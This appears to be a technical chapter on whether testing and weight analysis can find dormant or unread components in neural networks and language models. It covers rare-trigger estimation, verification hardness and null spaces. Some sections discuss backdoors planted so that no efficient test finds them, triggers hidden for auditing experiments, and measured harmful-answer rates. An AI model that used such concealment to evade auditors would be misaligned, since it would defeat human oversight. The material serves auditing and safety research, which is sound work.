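For some networks, a finite set of inputs is enough to test whether two settings of the weights and biases compute the same function. Sarangi and colleagues proved this for analytic networks. A function is analytic if, near every point, a power series gives its exact value. Tanh is analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a sharp corner. If an analytic network has q weights and biases, then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, two settings that give the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on all inputs. The number depends on 2q because it takes 2q numbers to describe a pair of settings. Each new input typically removes one dimension from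 the set of pairs not yet told apart, and after 2q + 1 inputs, only pairs that compute the same function are left.

The investigator has to know the architecture already, choose inputs from a continuous range and measure the outputs exactly. The last requirement is hard to meet. An analytic component that affects the output for even one input affects it for almost all inputs, but the effect can be too small for a computer to register. Suppose a unit computes 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.99))), a smooth switch that turns on near 0.99. At x = 0.5 its activation is about 10^−213. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding this to an output of 0.5 changes nothing.

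Recording the hidden activations helps a great deal. If the activation function is analytic, never takes the same value twice and is not a polynomial, the number of inputs only has to exceed the largest layer width. For almost all settings, the recordings then fix the weights themselves. Undoing the activation function gives, for each layer,

σ⁻¹(activations of this layer) = W·(activations of the previous layer) + b

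which is a set of ordinary linear equations for W and b. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 weights and biases. The theorem for outputs calls for 22,603 test inputs, while the one for recordings needs only 101.

An investigator could identify an unread unit from the recordings, because the equations would give its outgoing weights as zero. But "almost all" excludes networks with a cancelling pair of tanh units. The two units have equal activations on every input, so the equations determine only the sum of their outgoing weights. Weights of 4 and −4 fit the recordings as well as 0 and 0. An investigator would need to remove one of the units or look at the weights to tell these two cases apart.

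For ReLU networks, no finite set of inputs fixes the function. Sarangi and colleagues prove it with a "hat", a function that is zero everywhere except in a narrow gap between two test inputs. Suppose the tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three ReLU units make a hat between 0.42 and 0.48:

y = 100·relu(x − 0.42) − 200·relu(x − 0.45) + 100·relu(x − 0.48)

```
output
  3                        /\
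                          /  \
                         /    \
  0  --o------o------o--/------\--o------o------o--
      0.2    0.3    0.4         0.5    0.6    0.7
```

The circles mark test inputs, and the drawing stretches the gap that contains the hat. The output rises to 3 at x = 0.45 but is exactly zero at every test input. Moving the hat to another gap gives a different network with the same test results. More tests make the gaps narrower, but a hat can be narrower still, and larger weights can make it arbitrarily tall. Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help either, because even if every answer so far is zero, there is still a gap that could contain a hat.

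This impossibility depends on the inputs being continuous. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited prompt length has finitely many inputs, so testing them all is possible in principle, but there are far too many to test in practice.

Random testing of ReLU networks gives a weaker guarantee. Any network that matches the target on enough random inputs is probably close to it on average. Sarangi and colleagues show that the number of inputs needed grows roughly as q·ln(q) times the number of layers, or just q·ln(q) with recordings from the hidden layers. But a narrow hat function barely affects the average, so components with rare triggers can go undetected.

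### Recurrent networks and their feed-forward twins

Most of these theorems compare networks within one family, such as tanh networks with a single hidden layer. If a network could belong to any of several families, its outputs may not even show whether signals inside it travel in loops.

In a feed-forward network, signals pass from layer to layer in one direction. In a recurrent network they also feed back, so the state at each step depends on the state before it. An engineer can unfold a recurrent network into a feed-forward one by copying it once for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. For any fixed number of steps, the unfolded network gives the same outputs as the original.

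*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that different networks can give the same outputs to argue against theories that tie consciousness to a system's internal causal structure. Its main target is integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number, φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) defines φ as how much of a system's causal power over itself is lost when the system is divided into parts, using the division that loses the least. A purely feed-forward network has a φ of zero, so according to the theory it is never conscious.

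The argument has four premises:

1. Science has to rely on physical measurements, which in the case of consciousness rest on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and the other way round.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

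Doerig and colleagues conclude that these theories are false if their defenders accept that the feed-forward twin can be conscious, and outside science if they insist that it isn't, because no experiment could then support the theories.

The construction also works in reverse. Doerig and colleagues describe inserting a recurrent device with an arbitrarily high φ into a feed-forward network, followed by a part that exactly undoes the device's effect. This cancelling pair raises the network's φ without changing its behaviour.

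Unfolded networks are usually much larger than the originals, so size might distinguish them. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) removes that difference by comparing two circuits that each have three bits of memory. Both control a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters, and both pass through eight matching states, but they use different binary codes for those states. One code requires feedback and gives a φ above zero, while the other needs only one-way connections and gives a φ of zero.

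*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how well behaviour and recordings can distinguish such a pair. One network is recurrent, with four noisy parity units, and the other is a feed-forward chain. Two updates after the input, their outputs have exactly the same probabilities, although φ is 0.28 bits in the first and zero in the second. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell which network it is, however many trials they run (in the paper's terms, the information distance is zero). Recording a single interior unit, even with a sensor that makes errors, gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

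Training can also produce different mechanisms for the same task. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in 1 network.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

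Only the second and third premises matter for finding hidden components, and both are hard to dispute. The third explicitly allows internal measurements, and the result with 17 trials shows how little internal access can be enough. Critics of the argument mostly attack the fourth. If measurements of brain activity may count as evidence, the two systems are no longer empirically identical and the dilemma no longer arises. But a recording that shows which network has feedback does not show which one, if either, is conscious, so the critics still have to explain how the internal evidence bears on consciousness.

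Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that researchers can validate a theory of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. They can then extend a theory that succeeds there to infants, animals and machines. On this approach, the claim that a network's feed-forward twin lacks experience is an extrapolation from the human evidence, and the twin's identical reports do not refute it.

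Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this undermines integrated information theory's starting point. The theory takes its axioms from first-person reports. If a system could give all the same reports without any experience, then experience makes no difference to what anyone reports, and by the theory's own account we could not trust those reports.

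Hanson and Walker argue that the disagreement depends on what people infer consciousness from. If people infer it from behaviour, the pair of tollbooth circuits refutes integrated information theory. If they infer it from the detailed states of the circuit, the theory can't be refuted, because its predictions are based on those same states.

Kanai and Ma accept that their earlier construction, which used only inputs and outputs, could not distinguish a recurrent system from its unfolded version or from a giant lookup table. To fix this, they describe a system by how every relevant intervention, internal or external, would change every relevant reading, internal or external. Two systems count as the same only if they match on all of these effects. Which interventions and readings are relevant depends on the theory of consciousness being applied.

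## Parts that respond only to rare inputs

Real tests cover only a sample of a network's possible inputs. If the sample is random, the chance of missing a dormant component depends on how often it fires.

### How many tests a rare trigger takes

Suppose a component fires on a fraction p of inputs. One random input misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent inputs all miss it with probability

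(1 − p)^N

Unit E of the six-unit network fires on 1% of inputs, so 100 tests have a 37% chance of missing it. If a component fires on a small fraction p of inputs, an investigator needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of catching it. A component that fires on one input in a million would require about 3 million tests.

If a component responds to only one input in ten million, 3 million random tests have a 74% chance of missing it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people now send language models billions of queries a day. A service that answers a billion queries a day would receive about 100 that activate the component.

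The formula assumes that the tests come from the same source as real inputs, because p depends on the inputs as well as the component. If the toy network's users send only values between 0.9 and 1, unit E fires on 10% of their inputs, but tests that cover only 0 to 0.9 will never make it fire, however many are run.

How often a language model shows a behavior can depend heavily on how the test prompts are chosen. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model write 20,000 tokens or more. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% with one way of generating prompts and 0.93% with another. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the question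 was reworded in one ordinary way.

Random sampling is a second source of rare events in language models. A model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, and that token becomes part of the input for the next. A component can therefore be inactive in one reply and active in another reply to the same question. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

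### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

An investigator can estimate a very small probability by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For unit E, the investigator could draw random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest outputs, which lie above about 0.9. The investigator then makes small random changes to these inputs and discards any new input whose output falls below 0.9. The top 10% of the new set have outputs above about 0.99, where E is active. Multiplying the two fractions gives the correct probability that E is active, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

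Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 language models, using only prompts and replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. Over three further rounds of 900 prompts each, they raised the threshold to 1,719, then 8,118, then the target of 20,000. About a third of the replies in the last round reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The same total number of random prompts would have produced about one reply of that length.

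In the four cases where the researchers also sampled directly, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The prompts were strings of 40 tokens generated from random numbers, and a safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude, so the results do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

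This method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to the trigger. The toy network's output does this, but the output of the narrow ReLU hat from the previous section does not, because every input outside its gap scores zero. The network's internals may provide a better score. A unit's total before ReLU, such as x − 0.99 for unit E, shows how close the unit is to firing even while its activation is zero.

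Another method, importance sampling, makes the rare behaviour more common, then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues added a fixed vector to a model's residual stream to make it more willing to give harmful answers. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, this matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the weights, and it works poorly if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give.

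Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the most extreme results of a test. They measured the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, called its elicitation probability, and fitted a curve to the ten highest values. They assumed that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is 10^−2.

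The researchers tested this on machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

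Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Extrapolation also requires the worst unseen cases to continue the trend of the worst seen ones, and a dormant component can break that trend. Suppose 100 tests of the toy network all fall below 0.99. The ten highest outputs will probably lie between about 0.9 and 0.99, so extrapolating from them would give a maximum near 1, but unit E makes the true maximum 2.

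Another approach is to search activations instead of prompts, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) did in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They estimated how often a given token would be a model's top prediction, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They fitted a probability distribution to recorded final-layer activations, then moved through it in stages towards activations that would produce the token. Earlier methods that searched prompts often found none that produced the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. An earlier method that used activations avoided this problem but tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

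The true probabilities needed for the comparison came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs through models with only one, two or four layers. Even then, a one-in-a-billion event turned up only about four times. Parulekar and Liu also warn that the search can reach activations that no text would produce. In the toy network, such a search could count unit B as a risk, although no permitted input activates it.

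Some of these methods return examples as well as a probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) examined completions with extreme readability scores from a small story-writing model and found that they were highly repetitive. An investigator can use such examples to start looking for the components responsible. But all these methods require someone to specify the behaviour in advance, so they can still miss a component whose effect nobody thought to measure.

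### What the weights can prove

An investigator who has a network's weights can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event without running any inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from a known distribution of inputs and calculate the averages and correlations of the activations it produces, layer by layer. They also correct for distributions that are not bell-shaped. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would almost always contain no example of the event. But the method's guarantees hold only for wide networks with random weights, and trained networks remain an open problem.

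For some units, the weights are enough to prove that the probability of firing is exactly zero. Unit B computes relu(x − 2), and x lies between 0 and 1, so x − 2 lies between −2 and −1. It is never positive, so B never fires. This calculation, called an interval bound, covers infinitely many inputs, which no finite set of tests could do. The same calculation for unit E gives a range from −0.99 to 0.01, so E might fire. Setting x = 1 confirms that it does.

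In deeper networks, interval bounds are often too loose to show whether a unit can ever fire. Suppose a later unit computes relu(D1 − D2 − 1), where D1 and D2 each range from 0 to 3 and are always equal. The total inside the relu is always −1, so the unit never fires. But the interval calculation treats D1 and D2 as if they could vary independently, so it gives a range of −4 to 2 and can't rule out firing.

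Better methods track how each activation depends on the input. Here, 3x − 3x − 1 simplifies to −1, which proves that the unit is silent. The result is exact because neither D unit crosses zero within the range. For a unit that does cross zero, such as E, the method can bound the ReLU above and below with straight lines, which again loses some precision. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, a program can analyze the case where the unit is on separately from the case where it is off. With n undecided units, there are up to 2^n cases.

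### Why no fast method works for every network

Nobody knows how to avoid this growth in general. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard. The idea is to build a network that checks answers to a logic puzzle. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, then

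1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when that condition holds and 0 when it fails. For a puzzle with m conditions, a final ReLU unit adds up the m results and subtracts m − 1. Its total is 1 if every condition holds and 0 or less otherwise, so it fires only on a solution. A few extra units that penalize values between 0 and 1 extend the argument to continuous inputs.

A fast method for deciding whether a given unit can fire would therefore solve every puzzle of this type. Such a method exists only if P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have not ruled this out, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, note that the conjecture that P ≠ NP has extensive theoretical and empirical support.

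Showing that a unit can fire is easier to confirm than showing that it never does. One input that makes the unit fire is enough, and anyone can check it by running the network. A proof that the unit never fires may have to cover a huge number of cases.

This result concerns the worst case, and programs do well on many particular networks. *Reluplex* checked networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units, and its developers reported that it could handle networks ten times as large as earlier techniques could. By 2026 the networks in an annual competition for such programs included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer. Under the rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the time limits for all the questions in one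 benchmark can total at most six hours, on a rented machine with at most one graphics processor.

These sizes can be misleading because a typical question covers only a tiny region of inputs. For example, a program might have to prove that a network gives an image the same label if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Most units stay either on or off throughout such a region, so the program has few cases to check separately. Proving that a unit stays silent on every possible image is a much larger task, and proving it for every possible prompt to a large language model is far beyond these tools.

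Many verification programs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them when running the network. Ladner and colleagues note that an example very close to a boundary can count as valid or invalid depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. A proof that a unit's total stays just below zero might therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

### Searching for groups of units

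Researchers often want to know which units together produce a behaviour. In this research, a circuit is a subset of a network's units with the connections between them. It is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when every other unit is removed. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, even for a single known input.

One of the proofs uses the problem of finding k people who all know one another. The proof's ReLU network has a unit for each person, a unit for each pair who know each other, and two more units. It has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 units if and only if such a group exists. For a group of three, the circuit has eight units.

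A year later, the same researchers studied many related questions in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). The table gives four of their results for networks made of fully connected layers.

| Question | For known inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which units fire on every input in one list and none in another? | Fast | Open |
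| Is there a small circuit that is sufficient by itself? | NP-complete | Harder still, under standard assumptions |
| Is there a small set of units whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given list? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, "no" answers can be checked quickly, but there is no known quick check for "yes" answers.

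An investigator can easily check whether a component responds to any input on a list by running those inputs and reading the recordings, but this doesn't help with components that stay dormant on all of them. Testing whether a group of units is inert can mean checking every subset of the group. For ten units on one input, that takes at most 1,024 runs, but 40 units have about a trillion subsets. The problem is manageable when an investigator already suspects a short list of units, and much harder when the list is the whole network.

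Adolfi and colleagues also show that many of these problems stay hard even if the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough. Some weaker questions are easy. For example, an investigator can find a sufficient circuit and a unit essential to it by deleting units one at a time until the output first changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient for that input, and the last unit deleted is the essential one, though the circuit may still contain many useless units.

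Trained networks could in principle have structure that makes the hard questions easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They note that the NP-complete questions can be translated into logic puzzles, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. The corresponding question about a small sufficient circuit for all inputs probably can't be translated efficiently in this way.

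### Behaviours that no efficient test can find

NP-hardness shows that some networks are hard to check, but not that anyone can easily produce one. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, that under standard assumptions someone can plant, in some networks, behaviours that no efficient test will find. The limit is on computation, so an investigator with unlimited time could still find such a behaviour by trying every input.

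Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a case by accident. Training strengthens a response when that response improves results on the training examples, so building a specific response to a secret input would normally require examples that contain that input or something similar. Anyone with the training data could use those examples as tests. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for making a response hard to find.

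A network could learn a unit that fires only on the solution to a hard problem. For instance, a model that has learned multiplication might have a unit that fires when a prompt contains a large number and its correct factors. Finding a prompt that activates the unit for a particular large number could be as hard as factoring that number. But the unit would also fire for 15 = 3 × 5, so simple tests would reveal it. A deliberately planted trigger might not have easy cases like this.

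These arguments make an accidental case unlikely but don't rule it out. Training does little to constrain what a network does with inputs very different from its training data, and a component that is useful on common inputs may have unexpected effects on rare ones. These effects can be hard to find even though nobody hid them. Someone who controls the training data can also plant a trigger through otherwise ordinary training. Some of the auditing experiments described later use this method to hide behaviours for others to find.

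Wu and colleagues conjecture that analysing a network's workings can estimate its average behaviour as well as any other method, provided that the analyst also knows how training or some other process selected the weights. They expect analysts to need this information for both trained networks and deliberately constructed ones. If they are right, a developer who keeps the training data and intermediate versions of a model could find rare behaviours that an outsider with only the final weights would miss.

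## Activity that later layers do not read

A component can be active on every input and still have no effect on the output, because nothing later in the network responds to it. Unit C of the six-unit network is an example. In a larger network, unread activity may involve many units together, and investigators have to work out which patterns of activity have no effect.

### The null space of a matrix

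Suppose a layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W. The null space of W is the set of all changes v for which Wv = 0. Adding one of these changes to h doesn't affect the result, just as adding a silent source doesn't affect a sensor's reading. Raising D1 and D2 of the six-unit network by equal amounts is one such change.

The null space of a layer's matrix can be large. In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its last hidden layer had 256 units, and the final matrix turned their activations into ten scores, one per digit, so the matrix's null space had at least 246 dimensions. It took 248 directions to cover 99.99% of the variation in the recorded activations. At least 248 + 246 − 256 = 238 independent directions of variation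 therefore had no effect on any score.

Transformers leave less room for exact null spaces. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest of which has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each attention head reads the stream through matrices that produce only 128 numbers, so each of these matrices has a null space of at least 3,968 dimensions. But each layer's MLP block reads the same stream with 11,008 neurons, and the final matrix turns it into 32,000 token scores. Matrices with more rows than columns, like these, normally have no null space apart from v = 0. They may still respond very weakly to some directions, so in a language model it is more useful to ask how much effect a direction has than whether it has any.

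### Changes that leave every output the same

A network does more than multiply by one matrix. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a definition that covers all the later computation at once. If ψ is the function that turns an internal state into an output, and X is a set of internal states, the behavioural null space is

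N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

Whether a change belongs to the behavioural null space can depend on which states are in X. Grant and colleagues consider a part of the state that affects later layers only through its sign. If one such number is either −2 or 2 in every state in X, adding 1 never changes its sign, so that change belongs to the null space. If X also includes a state in which the number is −0.5, adding 1 changes the sign there, and the change no longer belongs. Adding 3 is excluded in both cases because it turns −2 into 1.

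The later layers do read this number, even though some changes to it have no effect. To show that activity is unread, an investigator must show that the output stays the same for every value the activity can take, in every state that a permitted input can produce. If X contains only the tested states, a direction may look unread because the component that reads it is dormant in those states.

A change can also alter the intermediate steps of a computation without changing the output. If D1 and D2 rise together, both activations change, and their effects cancel only when the network adds them. Grant and colleagues point out that such a change does not affect claims about the whole computation but can affect claims about its intermediate steps, which is one way interventions can mislead.

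### How much a small change moves the output

Nobody can check every state of a large language model, so researchers often measure what small changes do around one state at a time. The last step of a language model turns its token scores, or logits, into probabilities p with a formula called softmax. The calculation needs two matrices. The Jacobian J lists how fast each logit changes as each internal number changes. The softmax term F = diag(p) − ppᵀ converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. Together they give

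G = JᵀFJ

If an experimenter adds α times a direction v to the state, the output shifts by about

½α² · vᵀGv

This shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical.

Take a model with two possible tokens, each at 50%, and three internal numbers. The first number raises the logit of one token, the second raises both logits equally, and the third raises neither:

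J = [1 1 0; 0 1 0]

F = [0.25 −0.25; −0.25 0.25]

G = [0.25 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 0]

Only the first number affects the probabilities. The second shifts all the logits equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between them. If the first number rises by 0.2, the formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.005, close to the exact value of 0.00499. For a change of 4, the formula gives 2, but the exact value is 1.33. Sensitivity is also lower when the model is more confident. If one token already has a probability of 99%, the 0.25 in G falls to 0.0099.

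In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested the formula on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the measured one.

They also estimated how many directions account for the sensitivity. The eigenvalues λ of G give the sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², gives the effective number of these directions. If 30 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 30. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones.

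Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, studied the same matrix with different experiments. They made equal-sized changes along its most sensitive directions and along perpendicular directions. At almost every layer, changes along the sensitive directions shifted the output by orders of magnitude more.

### Why the other 99% may still matter

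A participation ratio gives very little weight to weakly sensitive directions, so these results do not show that later layers ignore 99% of the residual stream. For example, if ten directions have a sensitivity of 1 and a thousand have a sensitivity of 0.01, the thousand weak directions account for half of the total sensitivity, but the ratio is only about 40.

G also describes only the effects of small changes. In the six-unit network, the input to unit E's ReLU is −0.49 when x is 0.5. Raising that input slightly does not change the output, so a local measurement gives a sensitivity of exactly zero, but raising it by 0.5 switches E on and adds 1 to the output. A direction that feeds a dormant unit can therefore look unread at every ordinary input.

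The effective directions also change with the context. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva calculated which direction would most raise the probability of words tied to the concept in each of several neutral texts. In early layers, the directions for one concept were nearly perpendicular from text to text. When they used a direction from one text in another, it kept less than 10% of its alignment with the concept in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. If every context used 30 directions and no two contexts shared any, 137 contexts would be enough to use all 4,096 dimensions of a stream.

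A direction with little effect on the next word may affect a later one. Shafran and Geva gave a model the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for "green" at different positions. By their local estimate, adding it at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability that the model would answer "green" as adding it at the last word, seven positions later. An investigator who checked only the word right after each change would miss this later effect. Effects shrank with distance in their experiments, and they added up the effects on the current prediction and the next eight. That cut-off is reasonable for typical effects, but it cannot rule out a component that stores something for use a thousand words later.

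### Adding up effects over time and over inputs

Control engineers deal with delayed effects by adding up everything a state does to later outputs. For a linear system of the kind Kalman studied, with matrices A and C, the observability Gramian is

M = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …

If the system starts in state v and receives no further input, vᵀMv is the sum of its squared outputs. Mabrok and Zafari (2025) explain in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* that small eigenvalues of the Gramian M correspond to parts of the state that are hard to observe from the output.

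The four memory cells described earlier show how the ranking works. Cells p and q hold the latest input, the values in r and s halve at every step, and the output is p + r.

| Starting state | Outputs | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1, 0, 0, … | 1 |
| r = 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 4/3 |
| q = 1 or s = 1 | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| p = 1 and r = −1 | 0, −1/2, −1/4, … | 1/3 |

The state in the last row affects later outputs but not the present one, so a method that measures only the present output would score it as zero. Mamba2 language models carry a running state from one token to the next, and *GHOST* (2026) uses such a method on them, on the grounds that effects on later outputs fade quickly.

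For a network without a running state, researchers can average over inputs instead of summing over time. Hamadouche and Hussain averaged JᵀJ over 256 images of digits. Squared effects are never negative, so they cannot cancel in the average, and a direction scores zero only if it has no local effect on the output for any of the images. With ten output scores, at most ten directions can have an effect for any one image. However, covering 99.99% of the average sensitivity in the first three hidden layers took 218, 218 and 215 directions out of 256, because the directions that had an effect differed between images. In the last hidden layer the number stayed at ten, because the final matrix is the same for every image.

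A Gramian can also rank single units by its diagonal entries, as Moon (2025) does in *From Black-Box to White-Box*. Each entry is the squared effect of one unit on the output. In the six-unit network, the entries are 1 for A, B, D1 and D2, 0 for C, and 10,000 for E. Like a search for outgoing weights of zero, this ranking finds C but misses the D pair. To find the pair, an investigator has to look at directions that combine units, such as raising D1 and D2 together, which scores (1 − 1)² = 0.

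A unit can have a high score without doing anything. Below x = 0.99, for example, E has the highest score but never fires. Hamadouche and Hussain therefore also ranked directions by combining their effect on the output with how much the activations vary along them. This left 114, 90, 63 and 10 directions in the four hidden layers. They trained a new network with layers of those sizes, and it reached 95.45% accuracy, compared with 96.60% for the original. The method is useful for making networks smaller but risky for finding inert parts. If every test of the six-unit network used x below 0.99, the method would discard E along with B, because neither would vary.

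All these scores depend on what counts as the output. Someone who sees only a model's text has less information than someone who sees its probabilities. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with GPT-2 in which more than 30% of the distinct sequences of hidden states produced the same text, even over as many as 100 tokens. Some of the differences between those sequences could still have affected the probabilities.

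### Signals that the vocabulary barely registers

Researchers often interpret an internal state by multiplying it by the model's final matrix and seeing which tokens score highest. Cancedda studied the signals this technique is most likely to miss and called them "dark". In each Llama 2 model, these were the signals in the 5% of directions to which the final matrix responds least.

Removing the dark signals from the residual stream after an early layer made the 13-billion-parameter model's predictions much worse. When Cancedda kept the dark signals and removed a different 25% of the directions after layer 12, the average prediction error rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. An attention head must divide a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far, and when none of them is relevant, it puts most of its attention on the first token. An early MLP block in this model writes a very large and almost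 entirely dark vector into the first token's stream, and this vector draws the unneeded attention. The attention heads therefore depend on this signal even though the final matrix barely responds to it.

### Massive activations

In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) built on Cancedda's analysis to study massive activations. These occur in a few coordinates of the residual stream, whose values grow far larger than the rest and stay large through most of the network, although any later layer could in principle subtract them. They studied Llama models with 135 million, 1.28 billion and 2.56 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. Each model had five to ten massive coordinates, and the largest value ranged from 280 in the smallest model to 3,920 in the 2.56-billion-parameter one.

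The researchers scored how weakly a weight matrix reads coordinate k of the stream by

read-blindness = 1 / (1 + s_k / s̄)

where s_k is the sum of the squared weights that multiply coordinate k, and s̄ is the average of that sum over all coordinates. A coordinate that the matrix reads with average strength scores 0.5, and one that it does not read at all scores 1. They used a matching score for writing. For each coordinate they took the highest score in any layer. The table shows the range of the four models' medians for massive coordinates.

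| Weights | Score |
|---|---|
| Attention, value (what a head copies) | 0.70–0.78 |
| Attention, query (what a head looks for) | 0.63–0.66 |
| Attention, key (what a head matches against) | 0.53–0.59 |
| MLP input | 0.59–0.66 |
| Attention output (writing) | 0.49–0.51 |
| MLP output (writing) | 0.49 |

For the value, query and MLP input weights, nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate. Later layers therefore read these coordinates less than they read others, though they keep writing to them, which helps to explain why no layer corrects them. "Blindness" is a strong word for this, though, because a score of 0.75 means that a coordinate still gets a third of the average squared weight, even in the layer that reads it least.

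Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained new versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model in which one read pathway could not ignore any direction. In one version they kept the value weights orthogonal, so that the matrix read every direction equally strongly. Ten massive coordinates still formed, and the largest value was 2,120, compared with 2,270 in the original. In another version they fixed the MLP input weights at random orthogonal values. Eleven massive coordinates formed, although the largest value fell to 681. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only slightly in the first version, from 14.21 to 14.24, and improved to 13.67 in the second.

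In both versions, the pathways that the researchers had not forced open remained read-blind, as they had been in the original model. The paper describes this as the model moving its read-blindness elsewhere, but the experiments are stronger evidence that no single pathway is necessary than that one pathway compensates for another.

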